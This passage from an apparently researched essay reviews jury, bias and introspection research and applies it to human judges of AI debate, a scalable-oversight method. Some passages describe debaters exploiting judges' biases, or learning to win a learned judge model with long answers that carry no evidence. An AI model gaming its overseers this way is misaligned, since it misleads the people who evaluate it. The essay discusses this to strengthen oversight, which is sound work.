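Much of the change came before the verdict. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) gave the same case to 125 students and told them only to memorise the arguments. The gap in ratings between the eventual supporters of each side grew from 0.77 to 2.18 before the students learned they would have to reach a verdict. After the verdict it was 2.67, so about three-quarters of the shift had already happened. A control group that rated the claims twice without reading the lawsuit showed no shift.

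Holyoak and Simon explain this with a process called constraint satisfaction, which treats every claim and both possible verdicts as parts of a network. A claim strengthens the verdict it supports, and that verdict strengthens the claim in return, while the two verdicts weaken each other. This continues until the network settles. For example, a student's slight preference for regulating online speech makes a verdict for Quest a little more attractive. That makes it easier to believe that Smith was spiteful, although his motives have no logical connection to whether online speech should be regulated. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that this process exaggerates the support for whatever people decide and leads to systematic errors in trials.

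Sorting people by their verdicts can't show what caused their ratings to change, so Holyoak and Simon ran another experiment in which they varied one fact. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies, and the other half read that he had a history of harming them. Only 28% of the first group decided for Quest, compared with 78% of the second. This difference is unsurprising because Smith's history bears on his motive, but ratings of the other points changed too. The two groups' average ratings across all the points except motive started almost level, at 0.01 and −0.27, and ended at −0.71 and 0.93.

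Some of this is sensible, since an investor with a record of honest criticism is more likely to have had good grounds for the message. It is less clear why his record should affect whether the message or bad management sank the company, but that rating shifted as well. Ratings on the two most obviously unrelated points, free speech and the newspaper comparison, moved in the expected direction, but the final difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a leaning spreads from one argument to others, but weaker evidence that it spreads to unrelated arguments.

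The basic pattern held up in later research with 306 mock jurors, which randomised the order of the evidence and which side each item favoured. Each juror's ratings again became more consistent with one another and with the juror's early leanings.

### An early favourite gets the benefit of the doubt

People who lean one way early should see the next piece of evidence differently, an effect psychologists call predecisional distortion. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes mock trials in which Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, looked for this effect. Participants first watched a 20-minute official video telling jurors not to form hasty opinions. They then read the case in stages and recorded which side each item favoured, which side was currently ahead, and how confident they were that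 it would stay ahead.

About 75% of the students distorted at least some evidence in favour of the side they thought was winning. Among 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse, 85% did, and their distortion was about twice as large. People who were more confident in the leading side distorted more. Carlson and Russo recommend delaying any overall judgement as long as possible, and mention unpublished evidence that people who know about the bias can reduce it.

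According to *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (2018), reviews have found distortion well beyond jurors, almost everywhere that people receive information over time, including among doctors and auditors. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (2016) reports that paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to remove it. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) notes that distortion is more likely when evidence is ambiguous, because people can read it in more than one way. The evidence in a debate is often ambiguous to the judge, who usually lacks the expertise to tell a strong technical point from a weak one.

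### What if people simply add up the evidence?

The main alternative is that people start with a belief and adjust it a little for each new item. Bayes' rule says how they ought to do this. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence are

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. If several items are independent of one another, their ratios are multiplied together, so their order makes no difference.

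Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is meant to describe what people actually do. In a simple version, a belief *B* and the strength *s* of an item of evidence both range from 0 to 1. Evidence for the claim raises the belief by *s*(1 − *B*), and evidence against it lowers the belief by *sB*. An item therefore has more effect when the belief has further to move in the direction the evidence points.

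Suppose a juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.5, and the prosecution and defence each have evidence of strength 0.6. If the prosecution goes first, belief rises to 0.8 and the defence then brings it down to 0.32. If the defence goes first, belief falls to 0.2 and the prosecution then brings it up to 0.68. The side that speaks last has the advantage, because the first side has moved the juror's belief to a point where the reply has more effect. A Bayesian juror given evidence with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 would finish at 0.5 in either order.

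Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that the last speaker's advantage would depend on the task and on when people give their judgement. For short, simple tasks, they expected the latest evidence to count most if people gave a judgement after every item, and the earliest to count most if they gave only one at the end. For complex tasks such as trials, they expected the latest evidence to count most either way, because people who can't hold everything in mind fall back on adjusting their opinion step by step.

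Earlier experiments on trials disagreed about which side the order of evidence favours. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the answer depends on when people give their judgements. They wrote a case with four pieces of evidence for each side, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, whose murder convictions the English Court of Appeal overturned in 2003. Among 81 people who gave a judgement after every piece, the average probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and the verdicts shifted too. The order made no reliable difference among another 78 people, who saw each side's evidence as a block and gave a judgement after each block.

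In a second experiment, 93 people received the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The final averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, again not a reliable difference. These groups were so small that a modest effect could have been missed, but the results contradict the prediction that people in a complex case always adjust step by step.

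The experiments also seem to support Bayes' rule. Qiao and Lagnado asked people how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not. When people judged piece by piece, their beliefs were generally close to what Bayes' rule implied from those answers. When they judged in blocks, their beliefs could be far from it. In the first experiment, people who judged in blocks with the defence last put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their own answers implied 63%. The difference might arise because people forget or play down evidence that doesn't fit the story.

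However, this comparison can't rule out predecisional distortion, because it only checks whether people correctly combined their own assessments of the evidence. If an early leaning has already changed those assessments, people can combine them correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a debate judge starts 60% confident in answer A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The judge then reads five neutral turns, but the leaning makes each seem to favour A by 1.5 to 1. Multiplying correctly gives odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. The judge is now 92% confident in A, although five neutral turns should have left that confidence at 60%.

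### Equal probabilities can lead to different verdicts

Both Bayes' rule and the belief-adjustment model produce a degree of belief. Turning that into a verdict requires a rule, such as finding a company liable if the probability that it is responsible exceeds one half. The psychologist Gary Wells showed in 1992 that people don't follow such a rule.

In his experiments, a bus kills a woman's dog, and she can't say which company owned the bus. One group of participants learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on the road. Another group learned that an attendant had recorded a blue bus there at about the right time, and that such records were wrong 20% of the time. On average, both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%. But only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

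Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé reproduced the result, now called the Wells effect, and looked for its cause in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999). When they made it easier to imagine a bus from the rival company hitting the dog, fewer people found the Blue Bus Company liable, although the stated probability stayed the same. This fits the story model fairly well, because the attendant's record puts a blue bus at the scene, while the company's share of the traffic adds no event to the story.

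Another possible explanation is that people understand the evidence but refuse to hold a company responsible on the basis of statistics. In 2012 Hal Arkes and colleagues found that people who decided for the company were more likely to agree that it is unfair to blame somebody without proof of direct involvement.

A debate judge doesn't have to hold anyone responsible, so this reason should matter less. But Bowman's instruction to stay at 50–50 until a debater has fully made the case could have a similar effect. A debater whose best evidence is that 80% of comparable drugs fail might then get less credit than one who cites an 80% reliable test of this particular drug.

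No single account explains all of these results. The belief-adjustment model explains why the last speaker gains when people give running judgements, which the story model doesn't. The story model explains why rearranging one side's evidence changes verdicts. Constraint satisfaction best explains why ratings of separate arguments move together, including arguments that belong to no story. None of them fully explains the Wells effect, because if people decided from one overall impression, we might expect their stated probabilities to change along with their verdicts.

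### What carries over to a debate transcript

Unlike jurors, debate judges receive material that two advocates have already arranged for them. That probably reduces the kind of advantage that Pennington and Hastie created by putting only one side in story order, but it may not remove it. Because the debaters alternate, one who fits a complete account into the opening turn may do better than one who spreads it over several. The supersonic aircraft question in Carro and colleagues' experiment concerned a series of events, but a question about statistics might have no story at all. Even then, the Quest experiments suggest that judges would make their views of the separate arguments fit together.

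The timing of the judge's ratings could matter too. Carro and colleagues' judges chose an answer before the debate and again after reading the finished transcript. If Qiao and Lagnado's results carry over, those judges should not have favored whoever wrote last by much. A judge who moves a confidence slider after every turn would be more likely to favor the last writer.

Asking judges for an answer before the debate may not bias them further, because people seem to form leanings without being asked. In one of Simon and colleagues' experiments, ratings of the arguments shifted just as much whether or not people had stated a leaning before they rated them. Recording the first answer also avoids relying on the judge's memory of it. In a small experiment by Holyoak and Simon, students tried to recall their original ratings a week after the verdict. Smith's supporters remembered an average of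 −1.32 when it had been −0.30, although the difference between the two sides' memories narrowly missed statistical significance.

Leanings might carry over from one debate to the next. After the Quest case, Holyoak and Simon's students decided a dispute about staff bonuses in which the newspaper and telephone comparisons came up again. Smith's character in the first case had a small effect on how students rated another argument in the second, about who deserved credit for the profits, but no reliable effect on their verdicts there. Someone who judges fifty related debates could still form a consistent set of opinions strongly influenced by the first few.

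For debate, the most important consequence concerns how much one can learn from a judge's ratings of individual points. If a judge gives answer A the better of six separate points, that looks like six reasons to trust the verdict. In the Quest experiment, everyone read the same case, so differences between people's ratings reflected their judgement and not the merits of the case. Before they read it, the ratings of the six disputed points were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.06. Afterwards the average was 0.42. The mean of *n* ratings that all have correlation *r* with one another is about as informative as

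*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ratings. With six ratings and a correlation of 0.42, that is about two. Asking a judge to score each point after the verdict would therefore provide a much weaker check than it seems to, whether or not judges can tell that their leaning has influenced the scores.

Recursive debate gives the judge fewer points to fit together, but the judge's view of the whole case can still affect the answer to the last question if the judge knows what depends on it. Suppose the outcome depends on whether one published paper is sound, and the judge has read the whole argument and already favours Alice. The paper may seem better to the judge because Alice needs it to be sound. A judge who saw only the paper and the question would have no such reason to favour it.

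Judging a case as a whole can also help. Someone who reads "the c_t purred" can fill in the missing letter from the rest of the sentence. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, argue that fitting things together this way usually serves people well but produces biased conclusions when the wrong elements dominate. A debater who misquotes a source once probably deserves less trust on other points, and a judge who scored every point in isolation would miss that.

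Distortion also doesn't always change the verdict. The judge who went from 60% to 92% confidence chose A both times, so only the calibration got worse. Accuracy falls when later evidence should have changed the judge's mind. Suppose the same judge, at 1.5 to 1 for A, reads a rebuttal that really favours B by 2 to 1. The correct odds would now be 4 to 3 for B. If the judge's leaning towards A makes the rebuttal seem to favour B by only 1.2 to 1, the judge stays with A at 5 to 4. Distortion therefore threatens an honest debater most when the judge starts out on the wrong side, or when the liar's opening turn is more attractive.

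## Can judges say why they decided as they did?

Judges can nearly always give reasons for a verdict, but it is harder to tell whether those reasons produced it. Some well-known experiments suggest that people mostly guess when they explain their decisions, while newer ones have found that people know a good deal about what influenced them. Their accuracy seems to depend on what the influence was and how researchers ask about it.

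### Confident explanations of the wrong thing

Much of the classic evidence against self-knowledge comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

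In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs and then answered questions, such as one asking them to name a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such questions, the word pairs raised the average share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

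People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the extract's impact. Students who had not read the description predicted that it would have much the same effect.

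Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their decisions by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing what did. These explanations should therefore be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

Experiments like these compare groups, so they can't show which individuals were wrong about their reasons. If the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers, about half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" may be the true explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph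 the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

People immediately noticed that the photographs had been swapped in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. In the remaining cases, people explained a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the face they had rejected had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so people sometimes kept their original reason after the swap.

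The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) performed a similar trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half of the swaps. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss the swap even when researchers take account of attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

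Choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely give a detailed reason that can't have caused their decision. A debate judge's confidence in their written explanation of a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is right. The experiments can't show that people were unaware of their reasons when they chose, because the experimenters swap the options after the choice.

### The case for self-knowledge

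Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of this research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences matter much. They argue that many experiments test awareness badly. In a fair test, experimenters ask people about the information they actually used, do so as soon as possible, give them the same cues they had when deciding, and avoid distortions such as a wish to please the experimenter.

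Newell and Shanks think the experimenters in the stockings study asked shoppers about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper looks from left to right, compares each pair with the one before, and prefers the new pair unless it seems worse. If the stockings are identical, she will choose the pair on the far right. When she says she chose on quality, she describes her rule correctly, and position mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare her to somebody who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics have misread the experiment, because they are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal.

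This is a good defence of the shopper, but it doesn't help much with supervising a debate. A developer needs to know whether an answer is more likely to win if it comes last. A judge who honestly says "the quality of the argument" doesn't reveal that effect, whether position influenced the verdict directly or through a rule for comparing arguments.

Critics also thought Newell and Shanks's conclusion could be taken too far. McLaren et al. (2014) agree that research hasn't established an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* objects instead that people may know what influences their decisions even if that knowledge isn't conscious, or plays no part, when they decide. Newell and Shanks have since gone further, arguing in their 2023 book *Open Minded* that much of the evidence for unconscious influences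 fails to replicate, according to Dewey's summary in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*.

### Do people know what weight they give to things?

A more direct test compares how much people say each factor matters to them with how much it seems to affect their decisions. Researchers ask people to decide many cases that differ in several ways, and use statistics to estimate how much each factor changed the decisions. They then ask the same people to rate the factors, for example by dividing 100 points among them.

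Early results were discouraging. In a 1972 study that Newell and Shanks describe, 13 stockbrokers chose stocks using eight factors. The weights they said they gave the factors correlated at only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their choices, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. People tended to overstate how much they relied on minor factors and understate how much they relied on major ones.

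However, some of the mismatch may come from the method. A doctor might treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs, because real patients often have both. If researchers invent patients who have one without the other, the doctor may rely on one sign in some cases and the other in others. Each sign then appears to have a moderate influence in the statistics, while the doctor rates both as very important.

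People also do better when they only have to recognise their own approach. In a study from 2000, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts, one of which displayed the weights inferred from that doctor's decisions, and asked them to pick the three most like themselves. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

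The most encouraging results come from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited about 300 people for each of three studies. In two of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. These reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at an average of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In the third study, which used real films, the average was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding single-attribute users from all three studies lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

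People could have worked out their weights by remembering what they had chosen. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how well they identified that person's weights. These observers' average correlation was lower than that of the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own behaviour no better than an observer could. People also knew their own weights better than specialists expected. On average, 147 decision researchers predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

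People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured about them reliably predicted it, including how much insight they felt they had. So choosing debate judges who say they know why they decide as they do would be unlikely to help.

The task also made introspection easier than a debate would. The attributes appeared in a table, the experimenters told people beforehand to notice how they were choosing, and people had 100 similar choices to look back on. Morris and colleagues accept that influences may be harder to report when they are less explicit. Knowing that size usually matters to you is also easier than knowing what determined one particular decision, which a judge has to explain after a debate.

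Some of the same researchers tested less obvious influences in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025). They gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases, then asked whether and how each bias had affected them. One was the decoy effect, which a debater could exploit by mentioning a plainly worse third answer. People's reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, so they had some awareness of being influenced, but their reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the differences in how strongly the biases affected them.

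### When a judge's report is more likely to be right

Taken together, the experiments suggest that people report an influence more accurately when:

- it is easy to notice and seems a plausible cause
- they are asked soon afterwards, about what they actually did
- they can recognise a description of it and don't have to compose one
- they were paying attention to how they were deciding

The last condition is the least certain. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses testing it by training people to direct their attention inward and then checking whether their stated weights match their decisions more closely.

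In the debate about Alaska and Bali, a judge moved by the reply about expedited passports can probably say so, because it stood out and was obviously relevant. The judge is less likely to report that Bali won because it came second or because its debater wrote more fluently. These don't seem like reasons to choose a destination, so they don't come to mind as explanations. Debaters might learn to exploit such influences, so judges' reports will tend to be least accurate about the tricks that developers most need to detect.

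Even when judges accurately report their reasons, they can give an argument too much credit. In the Quest lawsuit experiments, leaning towards one side made people see that side's separate arguments as stronger. A judge might correctly report finding an argument strong without realising that they had already leaned towards that side.

### Giving reasons can change the judgement

Asking judges for their reasons may also change their decisions. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who only gave ratings. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and analysing reasons again made their choices agree less with expert opinion.

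Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that this can happen when the reason that comes to mind contradicts the person's feeling. Someone who likes a jam might lower their rating because its lumpy texture is easier to put into words than its flavour. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a changed attitude could be better informed, but they think people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

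The jam experiment was small, and it measured agreement with experts, which is not quite the same as being right. The evidence for related claims is also weak. In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that 60% of people picked the best of several cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking carefully. Newell and Shanks point out that if unconscious thought were helping, distracted people should do better than both careful thinkers and people who decide immediately, and that experiments have rarely shown both advantages together.

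A debate judge differs from someone tasting jam because the debaters have already put the reasons into words. Making the judge explain the verdict might encourage closer reading, or it might favour whichever argument is easiest to repeat. Researchers could easily test this by asking half the judges to write their reasons before deciding and the other half afterwards, on questions with known answers, and comparing accuracy. Until then, recording the verdict before the explanation at least prevents the writing from changing it.

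### A decision can be predictable without being explained

Even if a judge can't explain a verdict, other people may be able to predict it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. In each case the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or required cash bail. The researchers represented each magistrate's decisions with decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, previous warrants and the type of charge.

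Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so the researchers collected all the good ones, which numbered 1,188 for one magistrate. They called a case "unexplainable" if every good tree for that magistrate failed to predict the decision. Such cases made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total, and about 18% overall. After removing them, the researchers fitted one small tree per magistrate, at most five questions deep. Each tree matched between 75% and 100% of its magistrate's remaining decisions, and 17 of the 21 trees matched at least 85%.

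Those percentages make the magistrates look more predictable than they are, because leaving out the cases that good trees get wrong raises accuracy. If researchers drop 18% of a magistrate's cases and a tree matches 85% of the rest, it has matched about 70% of the total, assuming it would have failed on the dropped cases. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so anyone who always predicted refusal would be right that often. The researchers partly dealt with this by weighting the two outcomes equally when they fitted the small trees. One magistrate's tree still averaged 93% accuracy across the two outcomes, so some of the patterns are real.

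"Unexplainable" in this study means only that simple trees couldn't predict the decision from court data. Often the magistrate could explain it. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, reading the magistrates' written reasons, and traced every one to an error or a gap in the data. For example, one magistrate had noted that the defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the database didn't record. (This doesn't prove that the written reason caused the decision. A magistrate who has to give a reason will probably write a plausible one.)

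Conversely, a decision can be easy to predict even when its cause is unknown. The 1,188 trees can't all describe how one magistrate thinks. Suppose young defendants more often have a parent in court who offers to take them home, and the magistrate responds to the parent. A tree that uses age would predict well, even though age itself plays no part in the decision. Morris and colleagues could draw firmer conclusions about what influenced their participants because they varied the homes' attributes themselves, whereas Manchanda and colleagues could not vary the facts of their cases.

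The difference matters if developers train a model to predict verdicts and let it judge most debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Suppose honest debaters usually write longer answers, so the model learns to favour length, while people respond to the evidence in those answers. The model will predict ordinary verdicts well. But debaters trained against it may then learn to write long answers with no evidence, which would win the model's verdict even if they never persuaded a person. A model of one judge may also fail for another. Manchanda and colleagues found that one magistrate's trees usually predicted other magistrates' decisions much less well.

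### What a written rationale can be used for

Written reasons can reveal misunderstandings and clerical mistakes. In the informal debate about theoretical computer science, a sentence from the judge about what the question meant might have exposed the misunderstanding that decided the verdict. In one of the Texas cases, the data recorded that the magistrate had granted a personal bond, but the written comments gave reasons against one. The form turned out to have several boxes ticked.

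Developers could also use judges' reasons to train a model of the judge. A bare verdict gives very little information about a 600-word transcript, and a note about which argument seemed decisive could help the model learn from fewer debates. Reasons aren't strictly necessary, though. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that AI systems have learned from people's judgements alone in simple settings such as Atari games.

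It is uncertain whether judges' rationales would help a model predict their verdicts. Newell and Shanks describe two studies in which weights inferred from people's past decisions almost always predicted their new decisions better than the weights they stated. But when other researchers used structured interviews with 19 flight instructors, the instructors' own accounts predicted better for 12 of them. Developers could find out whether rationales help in debate by training one model with them and one without, then comparing the models' predictions on new debates.

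Comparing verdicts with and without an argument is a better test of its influence than reading judges' rationales, which can't prove that the verdict rested on the argument they mention. Suppose 400 people judge a transcript, and half of them read a version without Alice's statistical argument. If 62% side with her when the argument is present and 60% when it is absent, it probably had little overall effect, even if most judges call it decisive. Nisbett and Wilson tested the description of the crib this way.

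This method can also miss arguments that influenced judges. An argument might win over some judges and put off just as many others, leaving the average unchanged. Or Alice might have two good arguments, either of which would be enough. Removing one then makes no difference, even if the judges who say they relied on it are telling the truth. Removing each argument separately, and then both together, would reveal that either was enough.

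### Does an unexplained verdict deserve less trust?

People can have good reason to rely on a judge who can't say what caused the verdict, because they can check the judge's results without knowing the causes. Suppose a nurse correctly predicts whether patients will deteriorate in 90 of 100 cases, which is much better than predictions made from the patients' charts alone. The hospital then has good reason to listen to the nurse's next warning, even if the nurse can only say that the patient looks wrong.

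This sort of skill is believable because of feedback. The nurse sees what happens to each patient and can learn from mistakes, and the hospital can count the successes. In a 2003 experiment that Newell and Shanks discuss, people learned to predict how suitable imaginary job candidates were from their test results, with corrections after each of 80 to 100 attempts. When asked afterwards which tests mattered, they rated the relevant ones clearly higher in only one of three tasks. The experimenters took this as evidence of unconscious learning. Newell and Shanks reply that people were asked too late, after 40 more predictions without feedback, and could easily have confused several tasks that used the same labels. Whether or not people were aware of what they had learned, the experimenters could score their predictions.

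A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. A judge might say, quite accurately, "I chose the answer with more numbers in it."

Debate judges can get feedback on practice questions with known answers, if experimenters reveal the answer after each verdict, but not on the questions for which people most want to use debate, because nobody has another way to answer those. Judges may never learn that they got such a question wrong, and a judge who has only grown more comfortable with the task could believe they have become better at it.

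Practice debates can still provide a track record, within limits. If a judge is right in 84 of 100 practice debates, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's true accuracy is about 76% to 90%. That estimate applies only to debates like the practice ones. Unlike the nurse's patients, who don't change their symptoms to mislead the nurse, debaters in training change their arguments to win, so a good record against last month's debaters may not hold against this month's.

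An accurate explanation would help developers predict where the judge is likely to fail. Suppose the judge's 84 successes came mostly from catching misquoted passages. If developers knew that, they would expect the judge to do worse in debates without quotations, and could test the judge on such debates before relying on the verdicts. If the judge instead credits a general sense of who is honest, developers don't get that warning. They would have to find the weakness by varying the debates, for instance by removing the quotations from some of the practice transcripts and seeing whether accuracy falls.

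## How often are juries right, and what do opposing experts do for them?

Juries have a centuries-long record of choosing between two advocates, which debate judges lack, but nobody can simply count how often juries are right, because the right verdict rarely becomes known. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, but few crimes leave DNA to test. Civil verdicts are even harder to check, because the jury may have to decide how careless a driver was or how much money would make up for an injury. Bornstein and Greene also point out in *Jury Decision Making* that juries mostly see close cases, because the parties usually drop or settle the one-sided ones.

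A jury's verdict can be legally correct but factually wrong. For example, a jury might acquit a burglar because the prosecution has only one shaky witness. In an AI debate only the facts matter, because the verdict is supposed to identify the true answer.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Researchers have got round the problem by asking what somebody else would have decided. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel sent questionnaires to court judges across the United States, who described 3,576 criminal trials and said how they would have ruled without a jury. Kalven and Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that the court judge and the jury agreed in about 78% of the trials.

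In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the exercise with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in four places and found 75% agreement. Both figures count half of the hung juries, which couldn't agree on a verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. The court judges in the newer study gave their answers before the jury's verdict, so it couldn't have influenced them. But their answers were hypothetical, and they might have decided differently if those answers could have sent the defendant to prison.

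Much of the agreement in three-quarters of trials could arise by chance, because court judges and juries both usually convict. Leaving out hung juries, Kalven and Zeisel's court judges would have convicted in 83.5% of trials, and the juries did convict in 67.9%. If both had convicted at random at those rates, they would have agreed in 62% of trials (0.835 × 0.679 + 0.165 × 0.321), compared with the 80% in which they actually agreed.

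Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, shows how to get from agreement to accuracy without assuming that the court judge is always right. Suppose that court judge and jury are each right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2.

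For 78% agreement, *p* is about 87%. (The equation has another solution, 13%, but then courts would be wrong 87% of the time.) Spencer leaves out hung juries, which raises agreement to 80% for the older trials and 77% for the newer ones, and he estimates accuracy at 89% and 87%, respectively.

These estimates are probably too high, because court judges and juries hear the same witnesses and can make the same mistakes. Suppose a convincing liar fools both the judge and the jury in 10 of 100 trials. They agree in those 10, so they need to agree in only 68 of the other 90 to reach 78 agreements in total. If they decide those 90 independently, they would do this if each were right about 86% of the time. The jury would then be right in only about 77 of the 100 trials.

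Spencer's estimate of jury accuracy also falls, from 87% to 82%, if court judges are right 10 percentage points more often than juries.

Spencer also fitted more detailed models to the newer trials, using ratings of the strength of the evidence. By these models' estimates, juries were right 83–85% of the time and court judges 87–88%. But the models also estimate that about 72% of the defendants were guilty, so convicting everyone would have been right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing in a debate.

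Giving guilty and innocent defendants equal weight makes the comparison with debate fairer. According to the models, juries convicted 86–87% of guilty defendants and acquitted 75–80% of innocent ones, an average of about 82%. Court judges would have convicted 97–98% of the guilty and acquitted 61–63% of the innocent, an average of about 80%. So the court judges' small advantage in overall accuracy seems to come from convicting more often in a set of trials where most defendants were guilty.

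These findings come from fewer than 300 trials, and Spencer could only infer guilt from patterns in the verdicts and ratings. A burglar who is guilty but whom everyone acquits for lack of proof may therefore be classified as innocent.

### Close cases are much harder

In some of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, court judges said whether the evidence was clear or the question was close. Spencer cites an analysis in which court judge and jury agreed in 614 of 675 clear trials (91%) but only 307 of 516 close ones (59%). Applying the formula to each group gives an accuracy of about 95% for the clear trials and 72% for the close ones. Debates are meant for questions that the judge doesn't already find clear, so I think the lower figure is more relevant.

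Eisenberg and colleagues found that agreement also varied by place, from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona, though the kinds of cases that reached trial may have differed too.

They found little sign that complexity caused disagreement. Court judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials that court judges rated low in legal complexity and 72% of those they rated high. The only hint that complexity might matter came from the 13 trials in which court judges thought the evidence was highly complex. Judge and jury agreed in seven of them. A debate about quantum chemistry is probably more like those trials than like an ordinary robbery trial, but 13 trials are too few to draw conclusions from.

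In 19% of all trials, the jury acquitted when the court judge would have convicted. The opposite happened in 6%. Eisenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because juries demand stronger proof. When court judges rated the evidence in the middle of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted in 65% of trials, while juries convicted in about half. A jury and a court judge can disagree in this way even if both read the evidence correctly. A debate judge can avoid such disagreements because neither answer has to meet a higher standard of proof than the other.

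Another explanation, from Kalven and Zeisel, is that jurors may feel free to act on values the law doesn't recognise when the evidence is close. Farrell and Givelber (2010) discuss this idea in *Liberation Reconsidered*. If the same thing happens in AI debates, a judge's prejudices will matter most on questions where the arguments seem evenly matched.

### Evidence matters more than who the jurors are

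Jurors respond to evidence. In the trials that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, juries convicted in 95 of the 97 cases where the jurors rated the prosecution's evidence as strong, and in 5 of the 29 where they rated it as weak.

However, the jurors gave these ratings after their verdict. In the Quest lawsuit experiments, people's ratings of the arguments moved towards the side they had chosen, and the same thing could have happened here. The court judges rated the evidence before the jury's verdict. By their ratings, juries convicted in 98 of 113 strong cases (87%) and 12 of 26 weak ones (46%). The difference between strong and weak cases shrinks from 81 percentage points to 41. (Some of this may just be honest disagreement between court judges and jurors about what the evidence showed.)

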